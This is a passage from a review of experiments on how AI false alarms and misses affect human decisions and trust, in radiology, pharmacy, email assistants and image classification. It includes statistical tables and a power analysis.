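In all of these experiments, people saw the AI's label before giving their own answer. Some systems instead check a decision the person has already made. *Beyond Binary Decisions* (Kim, Lester and Yang, 2025) extends the study of error types to advice other than a plain yes or no. An earlier experiment from the same group shows why errors in such advice are hard to classify as false positives or false negatives.

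*Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a pharmacist who mistakenly fills a bottle with drug Z instead of the prescribed drug X. An AI then identifies the pills from an image. If it mistakes them for drug Y, it still raises a warning, because Y was not prescribed. If it mistakes them for drug X, it approves the bottle and lets the pharmacist's mistake through.

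The researchers tested this with 35 students and a puzzle about rotated objects. On each of 60 trials, a student chose which of five images showed the same object as a reference image. The AI then displayed its prediction of the object in the chosen image, and the student said whether the choice was right. Students earned points for correct answers and lost points for wrong ones.

When a student had chosen wrongly, 62.7% of final answers were correct if the AI misidentified the image as some other object, compared with 24.2% if it misidentified the image as the reference object, which seemed to confirm the student's choice. Students also answered faster after this false confirmation, averaging 3.3 seconds rather than 4.8.

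This large difference between two kinds of AI error is not a difference between false positives and false negatives. If the aid's job is to detect the student's mistakes, false reassurance is a miss. The other error is effectively a correct warning, because the AI displays an object that doesn't match the reference and the student's choice is in fact wrong. Students who accepted what the display implied would always have been right after the warning and wrong after the reassurance.

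A false alarm in this task would be a trial on which the student chose correctly but the AI identified the image as something else. Such trials occurred, but Kim and colleagues give no results for them. The experiment shows that people often accept a miss when it agrees with what they have just decided, but it doesn't show whether they would give up a correct answer as often because of a false alarm.

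Even with those results, the comparison would not be clean, because when an AI checks a person's work, a miss always confirms her wrong answer and a false alarm always contradicts her right one. If people accepted more misses, they might be responding to the agreement rather than to the words "no problem". The tissue experiments avoided this by showing each sample and its label together. That design may be less realistic for pharmacists and others who check finished work. A 2025 trial with pharmacists, *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, does report their accuracy separately for advice to approve a drug and advice to reject it.

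## Are trained professionals swayed differently by the two errors?

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online workers who had just learned the task. A radiologist has practised for years without an aid, so wrong advice might sway her less. If Vicente and Matute are right that doctors mind a miss more than a false alarm, she may also accept an AI's false alarms more readily than its misses.

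### Cancers the computer did not mark

The early evidence about professionals comes mainly from computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In 2004, Alberdi's group had some readers interpret mammograms with CAD and others without it. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) reports that when CAD had missed a cancer, readers who used it recognised the cancer 21% of the time, compared with 46% for those who didn't. The two groups were made up of different people, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the readers.

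Alberdi and colleagues later described two ways in which a missing mark can lead a radiologist to miss a cancer. She may search the unmarked areas less thoroughly, or she may see something suspicious there but want stronger evidence before acting on it. The second response can be sensible because a screening programme can recall only a limited number of women. If the aid prompts extra recalls, she has reason to be stricter about unmarked areas. She may then miss some cancers she would have caught without the aid, even if she catches more overall.

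Even without an aid, mammogram readers fail to notice some cancers and notice but dismiss others, according to *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (2008). An aid can also affect whether they dismiss a cancer they have noticed. In an experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023), participants were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless mass when the computer's cue was wrong, although the same laboratory did not find this every time.

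Eye tracking gives more direct evidence about search. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) compared 12 breast-screening radiologists with and without AI. RSNA (2025), the radiologists' society that published the study, reported that with AI they detected cancer more accurately and gave more of their attention to suspicious areas. But paying more attention to one area leaves less for others. *The message matters* (2024) cites several experiments in which people missed more cancers with CAD than without it when CAD marked nothing or marked the wrong place. Wrong marks also led to more false alarms.

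False marks can even cause radiologists to miss something the aid has marked correctly. Alberdi and colleagues describe a radiologist who sees a correct mark surrounded by obviously false ones, concludes that the marks on that image are meaningless, and dismisses them all.

### Eight false alarms and four misses

Bernstein and colleagues tested both errors in one set of 90 chest X-rays. Six radiologists each read the whole set four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, each X-ray was labelled "Abnormal" or "Normal", and the experimenter also read the label aloud. The radiologists believed that the labels came from real AI programs, but the researchers had chosen them, labelling eight healthy patients "Abnormal" and four patients with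 cancer "Normal".

The labels stayed the same in all three AI sessions. In one session, the experimenter said that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would not. In the last session, the result would also stay in the file, and a box outlined the suspicious area on every image labelled "Abnormal". One radiologist partly saw through the cover story, so the researchers analysed only the other five. The table gives error rates on the planted cases, with 95% confidence intervals.

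| | Cancers missed (4 cases) | Healthy patients sent for CT (8 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% (0.4–16.0) | 51.4% (19.4–82.3) |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% (21.5–46.9) | 86.0% (67.5–94.8) |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% (17.7–38.1) | 80.5% (59.0–92.2) |
| AI result kept, box | 20.7% (9.4–39.6) | 80.5% (52.7–93.8) |

Radiologists made more errors with either kind of wrong label than in the session without AI. Every increase was statistically significant except the one for false alarms with a box (p = .052). Which label did more harm depends on the measure. The next table uses the session in which the AI's result was kept in the file and no box was shown.

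| | Wrong "Normal" | Wrong "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in errors | 30 points | 35 points |
| Share of otherwise correct decisions lost | 31% | 71% |
| Odds of an error multiplied by | 18 | 6 |

The measures disagree because the planted cases were not equally hard. Without AI, the radiologists almost always recognised the four cancers, but they sent about half of the eight healthy patients for a scan. It is easier to change a radiologist's mind about a doubtful image than about an obvious cancer, so the wrong "Abnormal" labels overturned a larger share of correct decisions. This does not show that radiologists find an "Abnormal" label more convincing than a "Normal" one. The two labels were also similarly reliable, with "Abnormal" right 84% of the time and "Normal" 90%.

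Five radiologists each read four X-rays showing cancer, which gives only 20 decisions per session. A single X-ray accounts for five of them, or 25 percentage points, so one unusual image could produce most of the 30-point rise in misses. The results show that a wrong "Normal" can make radiologists miss a cancer they would otherwise have seen, but four cases are too few to tell how often this would happen with other cancers.

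The effect of the box depends on even fewer decisions. Misses fell from 33.0% to 20.7% when the AI drew boxes (p = .04), a difference of two or three decisions out of 20. The researchers suggest that boxes save radiologists effort on the images that have them, leaving more attention for the rest. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice might also explain the improvement.

Radiologists also ordered more needless scans when they thought the AI's result would stay on file (86.0% vs. 80.5%, p = .03). Bernstein and colleagues suspect that agreeing with a recorded result feels legally safer. Misses rose by a similar amount, from 26.7% to 33.0%, but the increase was not significant (p = .13), perhaps because there were half as many cases. The results don't show that a permanent record makes radiologists defer more to an AI's false positives than to its false negatives.

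### When a false alarm reassures

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used a commercial AI made by Lunit and equal numbers of the two errors. Ten readers from the British National Health Service's breast-screening programme judged 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they judged the same mammograms with the AI, which had missed 14 cancers and marked the mammograms of 14 healthy women.

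The two errors seemed to have opposite effects. For the cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from 10 of the 14 cancers to between five and six. For the healthy women the AI had marked, readers did better with the AI, correctly clearing 39% of them compared with 21% unaided.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers concluded developers should concentrate on reducing misses, since readers may dismiss false alarms. An accompanying editorial drew the same contrast, according to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. But readers cleared more healthy women than before, which dismissing the false alarms would not explain, because it would have left that number unchanged.

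One possible reason is that many of the marks looked reassuring. The AI scored each area from 0 to 100 and marked anything that scored 10 or more. AuntMinnie shows a healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI made three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. A reader who was worried about an area might reasonably have taken a score of 35 as a sign that it was not very suspicious. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used software from the same company but counted a mammogram as flagged only if it scored at least 40. By that rule, this mammogram would not have been flagged, which is correct for a healthy woman.

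Alternatively, readers may have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round. That could explain both results, because it would lower their sensitivity on the missed cancers and raise the share of healthy women they cleared. The AI may have caused this shift, but having seen the set before may also have contributed, since everyone read it without AI first.

The eye-tracking results fit the idea that readers searched less when the AI marked no cancer, but the changes were small. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. On the falsely marked mammograms, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Taib and colleagues saw no such changes when the AI was right. That is odd for the missed cancers, because readers can't tell from a lack of marks whether the AI is right. The study included only six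 healthy women whom the AI had correctly left unmarked, so it may have been too small to detect a similar change on their mammograms.

### Does experience protect against both errors?

The readers in that study had a median of 14 years' experience, which may have helped them judge the AI's marks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) compared nine radiologists at three levels of experience. They looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) in 20 scans, once with a commercial AI and once without. In ten of the scans, the AI gave a false alarm, usually by marking a harmless loop or widening of a vessel. In each session, every reader had AI for half of the scans, so practice could not favour either condition.

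The radiologists rated whether each artery had an aneurysm, from "certainly not" to "certainly", and recommended any follow-up. The table covers the places where the AI raised a false alarm, with 30 ratings per group.

| Readers (three in each group) | Rated "certainly not": without AI / with AI | Recommended an MRI scan: without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with a year or less of neuroradiology | 19 / 7 | 9 / 21 |
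| Board-certified radiologists | 18 / 14 | 7 / 9 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 / 19 | 8 / 6 |

The false alarms reduced the share of ratings in which residents were certain a vessel was normal from 63% to 23%. The residents also recommended 12 more scans. The changes in the other two groups were not significant. The AI also helped the residents, who found every aneurysm with it but only 69% without it.

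Each group had three people, so one suggestible resident could have enlarged the difference considerably. The researchers had also shown everyone five correct examples to build trust in the AI and told them to look at its marks before the original scan. Both steps may have made the false alarms more persuasive than they would be in practice.

This experiment can't show whether experience also protects against misses, because all of the AI's errors were false alarms. There are reasons to doubt that it does. An expert who inspects a marked vessel can recognise a harmless loop, but that skill won't help with an aneurysm she never looks at. Many of the readers also assumed that the makers had tuned the software to find every aneurysm, and worried little about what it might miss.

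Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong advice in a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?* The 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images, and a purported AI suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

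These figures combine suggestions that were too high with suggestions that were too low, so we can't tell from them which kind was more persuasive. They also count any wrong category as an error, even if the radiologist would still have made the right decision about recalling the patient. Dratsch and colleagues separately examined how experience affected responses to suggestions that were too high. On their measure of bias, inexperienced readers averaged 4, moderately experienced readers 2.4 and very experienced readers 1.2 (also reported in AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*). This agrees with the aneurysm study, but both results concern errors toward a false alarm.

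Newer experiments have also combined the two errors in their figures. In a study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice about a third of the time, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents chose the correct management for 84% of simulated breast cases when the AI's risk estimate was right and 67% when it was wrong. Residents early in their training accounted for most of the harm from wrong estimates.

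### Rare diseases and unequal costs

Prevalence affects radiologists' decisions even before an AI gives advice. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues selected mammograms from 758 women screened at a Swedish hospital between 2010 and 2013. Half the women had cancer, a far larger share than in ordinary screening. Three radiologists read the mammograms without AI, then with AI six weeks later. Two of them read each mammogram separately, and any suspicion led to a joint decision about whether to recall the woman. The values of d′ and c in the table come from the reported counts.

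| | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 2.4 | +0.9 |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 | +0.2 |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 2.2 | +0.6 |

The original radiologists leaned strongly toward "no", while those in the study leaned slightly toward "yes". Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually realised how many of the women had cancer and unconsciously adjusted. Prevalence can't be the whole explanation, because d′ was also lower in the study. Unlike the study radiologists, the original radiologists knew about past biopsies and any symptoms the woman had reported.

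With the AI, the radiologists were better at distinguishing women with cancer from healthy women but less inclined to judge a mammogram positive. In their separate readings, they changed a positive assessment to a negative one 168 times and a negative one to a positive one only 6 times. In 57 of those 168 changes, the woman had cancer, though some women may be counted twice because two radiologists read each mammogram. The radiologists more readily dropped a positive assessment based on a subtle sign, such as a distortion in the tissue, than one based on a clear sign, such as tiny calcium deposits.

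The AI missed 118 cancers and raised only 15 false alarms. It flagged 276 women, while the radiologists had flagged 444 without it. Most disagreements must therefore have been over women whom the radiologists had flagged and the AI had not. This gave the radiologists many more occasions to withdraw a suspicion than to add one, so the results don't establish that an AI's "no" influences them far more than its "yes".

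In ordinary screening, about 0.4% of women have cancer, according to an editorial by the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare. A radiologist who sees one cancer in 250 women expects the next mammogram to be normal, and at that rate an AI's "no" is nearly always right. She would probably resist false alarms more and question misses less than participants did in these experiments, where at least half of the images showed cancer. The AI's misses might still cause fewer extra errors than in the laboratory, because she would overlook more of those cancers even without the AI.

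Professional pressures, however, can lead a radiologist to order a needless scan after a false alarm, even if the AI hasn't convinced her. The readers in the aneurysm study agreed overwhelmingly that finding every aneurysm mattered far more than avoiding false alarms. Two said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI's finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of a positive AI result, so a radiologist who disagrees has to justify herself. Experiments without real patients can't reproduce these pressures, which may be why the difference between keeping and deleting the AI's result was so small in the chest X-ray study.

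Trials in real clinics include these pressures, but individual errors are hard to study in them. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) explains that nobody knows a radiologist has missed a cancer unless it shows up later. Sánchez describes the largest recent example, a Swedish trial called MASAI that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. The researchers also counted the cancers that appeared between screening rounds, and found that sensitivity was higher with AI (80.5% against 73.8%), while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Any harm from the AI's misses was therefore smaller than the benefit from the cancers it helped to find. These totals don't show how radiologists responded when the AI was wrong.

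Baggage screening also involves rare targets and serious consequences for misses. However, Zhou's 2026 experiment, *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested 18 graduate students instead of trained screeners, and 30% of the bags contained forbidden items. Zhou compared ways of presenting the aid's advice at accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%, but did not separate responses to false alarms from responses to misses.

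In interviews, students whose aid was 70% accurate said they felt compelled to check every bag labelled "Safe", although by design that label was right 84% of the time and "Danger" only 50%. A "Safe" bag had about a one in six chance of containing a weapon or blade, so checking made sense for anyone who cared more about misses than about false alarms. Professional screeners find such items much less often and may be less inclined to keep checking.

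### Has any study compared the two errors on equal terms?

A fair comparison would expose the same readers to equal numbers of false alarms and misses, on cases they find equally hard without the aid. No study described here does all of this.

| | False alarms / misses | Unaided error rate on those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | 8 / 4 | 51% / 3% |
| Taib and colleagues | 14 / 14 | 79% / 29% |
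| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | 15 / 118 | Not matched |
| Kim and colleagues (aneurysms) | 10 scans / none | No misses to compare |

In the two studies that deliberately included both errors, readers found the false-alarm cases much harder than the missed cancers. Using equal numbers of each error from a commercial AI would not remove this difference in difficulty. An AI tends to raise false alarms on healthy tissue that also looks suspicious to people, so unaided readers will often make the same mistake.

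With simulated advice, researchers could better match the cancers and healthy images for difficulty. They could first have other radiologists read a large set of images unaided, then choose cancers and healthy images that those readers misjudged equally often, perhaps 20% of the time. They could put equal numbers of wrong labels on the two kinds of image and have half of the participants start with the AI and half without it. If wrong labels then raised the error rate from 20% to 50% on the cancers but only to 35% on the healthy images, different unaided error rates could not explain the gap. How participants weigh missed cancers against needless recalls still could, so the researchers would also need to ask how many needless recalls each participant would accept to avoid missing one cancer.

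## Which kind of error costs a system more trust?

To learn how much a person trusts an AI, a researcher has to ask her, because her decisions don't reveal it. Some radiologists, for example, felt obliged to follow up findings they doubted.

### Trusting an aid and following it

A 1995 model of trust by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman separates what people believe about someone from the risks they take based on that belief. Fike and colleagues apply the model to AI and treat trust as a state of mind that comes before action.

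Other researchers define trust as the behaviour itself. Chancey (2013) warned against this in *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics*, after an experiment in which 44 people flew a simulated aircraft while responding to a signalling system. The system was right either 90% or 60% of the time, and was prone to either false alarms or misses. The researchers measured trust halfway through the session so that the ratings would come before the behaviour they were supposed to explain, according to the 2015 article on the experiment. Trust partly explained why people's agreement with the system depended on its reliability. It did not explain how quickly they responded, or any effect of the kind of error on agreement or speed.

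A single trust score also doesn't show which of the aid's answers a person doubts. Two pilots might both rate an alarm 3 out of 5, one because she doubts it when it sounds and the other because he doubts it when it is silent. A researcher could tell them apart by asking how often the alarm is right when it sounds and how often it is right when it is silent. The researcher could also compare their answers with the alarm's actual predictive values, which is impossible with a rating of overall reliability.

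### Does lost trust explain the change in behaviour?

*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016) describes a larger experiment of the same type, in which 88 participants also used a signalling system during simulated flight. Each participant used the system at 90% and at 60% reliability. Half were in a high-risk group and half in a low-risk group. The system's errors were mainly false alarms for some participants and mainly misses for others. Participants rated their trust by how well the system performed, how well they understood its workings (process), and whether it served the purpose its designers intended.

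The false-alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance, and the miss rate affected reliance but not compliance. Meyer's analysis predicts this pattern. Dixon and colleagues, by contrast, reported in 2007 that false alarms affected reliance as well.

The researchers then used mediation analysis to test whether errors changed behaviour by changing trust. This method estimates how much trust changes when the aid makes more errors (a) and how much behaviour changes with trust when the number of errors stays the same (b). The effect of errors on behaviour through trust is a × b. For example, if extra false alarms lower trust by one point, and people with one point less trust comply 8 percentage points less often, then trust accounts for 8 percentage points of the drop in compliance.

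By this test, trust accounted for part of the effect of false alarms on compliance. A Bayesian version of the analysis favoured the conclusion that trust accounted for none of the effect of misses on reliance. This is stronger evidence than a non-significant result, which could also come from a small sample.

Chancey and Handley had proposed that trust matters only when a person faces an obvious choice and takes a risk by depending on the aid. An alarm creates an obvious choice, because the pilot has to respond to it or ignore it. When the alarm is silent, nothing prompts her to choose. After finding a few failures the system missed, she may look at the gauges more often without asking herself whether she trusts the system.

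The results for risk partly support this idea. When the researchers analysed the three grounds for trust separately, they found effects only in the high-risk group. There, false alarms affected compliance through ratings of purpose, and reliance through ratings of process. Chancey's dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), which appears to describe the same experiment, adds that false alarms first affected ratings of performance, which then influenced the other two. False alarms therefore had a small indirect effect on reliance, even though their overall effect on it was not significant. Misses did not affect reliance through any of the three grounds.

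*Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust* (Zhao, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2019), a proposal for a driving study, cites this experiment as showing that false alarms damage trust more than misses do. The mediation results alone can't establish that. If a × b is zero for misses, the reason may be that b, the effect of trust on checking, is zero. Misses could then lower trust as much as false alarms do, or more, while people's checking depended on something else. Settling which error damages trust more would require measuring a, the effect of an error on trust, separately for each kind of error.

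### An email assistant that was wrong half the time

One experiment that predates current AI assistants compared people's opinions of the same aid when it made each kind of error. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built a mock inbox with an assistant that highlighted meeting requests. Users could click a highlight to add the meeting to their calendar, but if the assistant missed a request, they had to enter the date and time themselves.

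The researchers expected, as many designers did, that people would prefer the version with fewer false positives. They analysed data from 325 online participants, who each dealt with 20 emails. Both versions were right on half of the emails. The researchers set accuracy this low so that the assistant would fall short of the 75% or so that people expected.

| | False-alarm-prone version | Miss-prone version |
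|---|---|---|
| Requests highlighted | 5 | 5 |
| Requests missed | 2 | 8 |
| Other emails highlighted by mistake | 8 | 2 |
| Other emails correctly left alone | 5 | 5 |
| Accuracy expected before use | 76% | 75% |
| Accuracy perceived after use | 71% | 57.5% |
| Acceptance before use (1 to 7) | 5.81 | 5.68 |
| Acceptance after use (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 5.12 |

People thought the miss-prone version was less accurate and accepted it less (both p < .001). Acceptance was the average of five ratings, including whether they would use the assistant and whether they found it annoying.

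Part of the gap in perceived accuracy may come from how the researchers phrased the scale. It ran from 0%, "Never correctly detects meetings", to 100%, "Always correctly detects meeting". Someone who took those words literally would report the share of requests that the assistant found, which was 5 out of 7 (71%) for the false-alarm-prone version and 5 out of 13 (38%) for the other. The average answer for the false-alarm-prone version was almost exactly 71%, so people may have been reporting that share rather than overall accuracy.

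The workload might explain the difference in acceptance, though the wording can't. Judging by the counts, people with the miss-prone version received 13 requests and the others only 7, so the first group had nearly twice as many meetings to arrange, and more to arrange by hand. Moving the threshold of a real assistant would change only which requests it caught, not how many arrived.

Kocielnik and colleagues think people preferred the false-alarm-prone version because its errors were cheap to correct. A user can ignore a wrong highlight, but to recover from a miss she has to read the email carefully and schedule the meeting herself. If a false positive takes her f seconds to deal with and a miss takes m seconds, the errors cost her:

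false-alarm-prone version: 8f + 2m

miss-prone version: 2f + 8m

The false-alarm-prone version's errors take less time to correct whenever f is less than m. If a false positive takes 3 seconds to correct and a miss takes 30, its errors take 84 seconds in total, compared with 246 for the miss-prone version. But if the assistant added meetings to the calendar without asking, and each false positive took 60 seconds to undo, the totals would be 540 seconds for the false-alarm-prone version and 360 for the miss-prone one. If recovery time drives acceptance, people should prefer the miss-prone version of that assistant, even though both versions would make the same mistakes as before.

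The researchers did not vary how much effort it took to recover from an error, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. They contrast their assistant with a film recommender, whose users easily spot a bad suggestion but don't notice when the system fails to suggest a good film. Their email users had to find and handle every request, so they were likely to discover the ones the assistant missed.

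Expectations also mattered. Some participants first saw a short introduction with the assistant's accuracy (50%), examples of its decisions, or a slider for trading one type of error against the other. Without an introduction, acceptance fell by about 0.8 points for the miss-prone version and hardly at all for the other version. With one, it fell by about 0.3 and 0.1 points, respectively. The groups without an introduction had only 21 and 23 people, but the comparison suggests that much of the drop in acceptance caused by misses came from disappointment, which a few seconds of preparation could reduce.

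### How much trust does one false positive cost?

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) later examined what makes a single error damaging. In the experiment, 364 people imagined they were either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children from harmful images. Each person saw an AI classify 14 images and then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. For most of them, the AI made one false positive, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The mistake came first, last or at a random point, and was either mild or severe. A separate group of 117 people had judged the severity beforehand.

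Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe false positive came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild one did. One participant wrote of the AI, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Some moderators who saw the mistake first said their opinion of the AI recovered as it classified everything else correctly.

Severity made less difference when trust was averaged over all positions: the mean was 3.03 in the high-severity groups and 3.27 in the low-severity groups (p = .039). The paper's table lists an effect size of 0.04 for severity, but the test result beside it implies about 0.01, which is small.

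Freel and colleagues also conclude that late, severe errors lowered trust more in the military setting. Compared with seeing no errors, a severe mistake at the end lowered trust by a significant 0.85 points among the military operators and a nonsignificant 0.55 among the moderators. But the moderators may have reacted in much the same way, because the two drops are not far apart, each group had only about 23 people, and the main analysis found no significant effect of the setting.

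The researchers left false negatives out of the experiment, partly because including them would have required more conditions and partly because people in their preliminary tests had responded differently to the two errors. The experiment therefore can't show which error reduces trust more, but it does show how easily a comparison could go wrong. Researchers could produce a difference in either direction by comparing a severe false positive with a mild false negative, or by putting the false negatives near the end of the session and the false positives near the start.

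Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, had 130 participants supervise a model that sorted pictures into cats and dogs. In each of five rounds, the model got 5 of 15 pictures wrong and marked all 5 errors with a yellow border for low confidence. For one group, the mislabelled pictures showed cats and dogs, which the model was supposed to recognise. For the other, they showed squirrels and other small mammals, which it had never learned to classify. The two kinds of error the study compared don't correspond to false positives and false negatives.

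People rated the two models similarly for performance, for purpose and for how willing they were to depend on them. Only the ratings for process differed significantly. People whose model failed on unfamiliar animals felt they better understood how it worked (3.18 against 2.85 out of 5, p = .039). With four ratings tested, a single result of that size could be chance, but it fits the driving experiment by Lees and Lee, in which people trusted a warning system more when they could see what had set off its false alarms.

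People's behaviour differed more clearly than their questionnaire answers. Those who saw errors on unfamiliar animals corrected fewer of them, 4.25 out of 5 per round compared with 4.57, and took slightly less time over each. Harris and colleagues suggest these people may have become complacent because the yellow borders made sense to them, but caution that the difference was small and may be spurious. If the difference is real, a trust questionnaire would have shown little of it, and the one rating that did differ would have favoured the model whose errors people corrected less often.

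### Interruptions, needless checks and missed threats

If the consequences of an error determine how much trust it destroys, whether false positives or misses destroy more trust should depend on the job. The table lists the consequences each error would have for users of several aids, and what researchers have found or predicted about trust.

| Aid | False positive | Miss | Effect on trust or acceptance |
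|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | A highlight to ignore | A meeting to find and schedule by hand | People accepted the miss-prone version less (Kocielnik and colleagues) |
| Collision aid for simulated drones | A needless check | A possible collision | Similar falls with both errors (Jackson and colleagues) |
| Warning system in a semi-autonomous car | An interruption | A possible crash | Larger fall predicted for misses (Zhao and colleagues) |
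| Image moderation | A harmless image to review or restore | A harmful image reaches a child | Severe false positives lowered trust more than mild ones; misses not tested (Freel and colleagues) |

Zhao and colleagues based their prediction on the consequences of each error, arguing that a false alarm in a car is a nuisance but a miss can cause a crash. They planned to pay participants for finding letters on a second screen while the car drove itself, and to deduct five points whenever its emergency brake came on. They also expected both kinds of error to reduce trust more on a straight road than on a winding one, because people would think a straight road easy for the car and forgive it less. But the winding road was meant to be more dangerous, so risk could have the opposite effect.

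In the drone experiment, trust fell by similar amounts after both kinds of error. How serious an error would be in real life may therefore not predict how much trust people lose, perhaps because nobody gets hurt in a simulator.

The consequences of an error may affect trust through the feelings they provoke. Schwark and Rice's *An affect-trust (A-T) model with regards to technological errors* reports two experiments on smoke detectors in which people's emotional reactions accounted for almost all of the effect that false alarms and misses had on trust. A detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast is irritating, and one that stays silent during a fire is frightening. Which error loses more trust would then depend on how strongly people react to each, and that could vary with whether they have ever been in a fire.

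Kim and colleagues (2025) studied pharmacists' trust in AI that checks whether a bottle contains the right pills, and found that trust rose when the AI displayed how uncertain it was. Drug Topics (2026), a trade publication, reports from the same study that a single error, such as approving a wrongly filled bottle (a miss), lowered trust by much more than several correct decisions raised it. But this compares errors with correct decisions, so it doesn't show whether rejecting a correctly filled bottle would have lowered trust less than a miss did.

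The person who loses trust in a system is also not always the person harmed by its error. A wrong highlight or a missed meeting wastes the email user's own time. But when an AI misses a cancer, the harm falls on the patient, and when a moderator removes a harmless photograph that an image classifier flagged, it falls on the person who posted it. If a teacher uses software to detect AI-written essays, a false positive could lead her to accuse an honest student, who will probably protest, while a student whose AI-written essay passes has every reason to keep quiet. The teacher would therefore hear much more about false positives than false negatives, regardless of which does more harm.

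Neither error reliably reduces trust more than the other. Misses reduced trust more with the email assistant, where they created work and users were bound to find them. With the drone aid, the two errors reduced trust about equally. Using only false positives, Freel and colleagues found that trust varied with how bad the mistake was and when it happened. The most we can predict for other tasks is that people will lose more trust after the error that they notice more often and that is harder to put right. No experiment described here has tested this by varying how hard both errors are to put right within one task.

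Trust is a poor guide to where a designer should set an aid's threshold. If a company tuned a cancer-screening AI to earn the highest trust ratings from radiologists, the AI might raise few false alarms but miss more cancers, because the radiologists would see every false alarm and few of the misses.

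## Why is a difference so hard to establish or rule out?

When an experiment finds no statistically significant difference between the effects of false positives and false negatives, the two errors may affect people equally, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. In Vicente and Matute's tissue-sample experiments, the type of error made no significant difference, and the article gives enough detail to calculate how large a difference would still be consistent with the data. Vicente and Matute did not report the intervals, sample sizes and combined p-value below, which are calculated from their published figures.

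### What "not significant" leaves open

Each participant in Experiment 2 saw ten samples that the AI had labelled wrongly. The table shows how many of those labels people accepted. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations across participants, in percentage points.

| | Accepted a wrong "positive" | Accepted a wrong "negative" | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning (49 people per cell) | 35% (40) | 24% (34) | +11 points | −4 to +26 |
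| Warning (50 people per cell) | 15% (27) | 19% (34) | −4 points | −16 to +8 |
| Average of the two gaps | | | +3.5 points | −6 to +13 |

Each interval extends about two standard errors either side of the gap. The standard error measures how much the gap would vary by chance from one sample of people to another. For participants who had no warning, it is

√(0.40²/49 + 0.34²/49) = 0.075

or 7.5 points, so the interval reaches about 15 points on each side of 11.

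All three intervals include zero, so none of the gaps is significant. But for unwarned participants, the data are also compatible with a gap of 20 points. With a true gap that large, people would accept 20 more wrong positives than wrong negatives for every 100 of each, which would matter to a designer choosing a threshold. The data count against a large gap in the opposite direction, because the interval for these participants stops at −4.

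(The tests in the article also covered five samples that participants classified after the AI was off, so its p-values don't correspond exactly to these intervals.)

### How many participants would be enough?

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. They often express the size of the effect as f, which for two equal groups is the gap between them divided by twice the standard deviation. The total number of participants needed for 80% power is then roughly

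N ≈ 7.85 / f²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that for four studies in five to reach significance.

Vicente and Matute report that Experiment 2, with 198 participants, could detect an f of 0.20 with 80% power, and the formula gives the same result. The typical standard deviation was 34 points, so an f of 0.20 means a gap of about 14 points. The next table shows what smaller and larger gaps would require. Its last column gives the chance that a study the size of Experiment 2 would find a significant difference.

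| True gap | Participants for 80% power | Power with 198 participants |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 160 | 87% |
| 10 points | 360 | 54% |
| 5 points | 1,450 | 18% |

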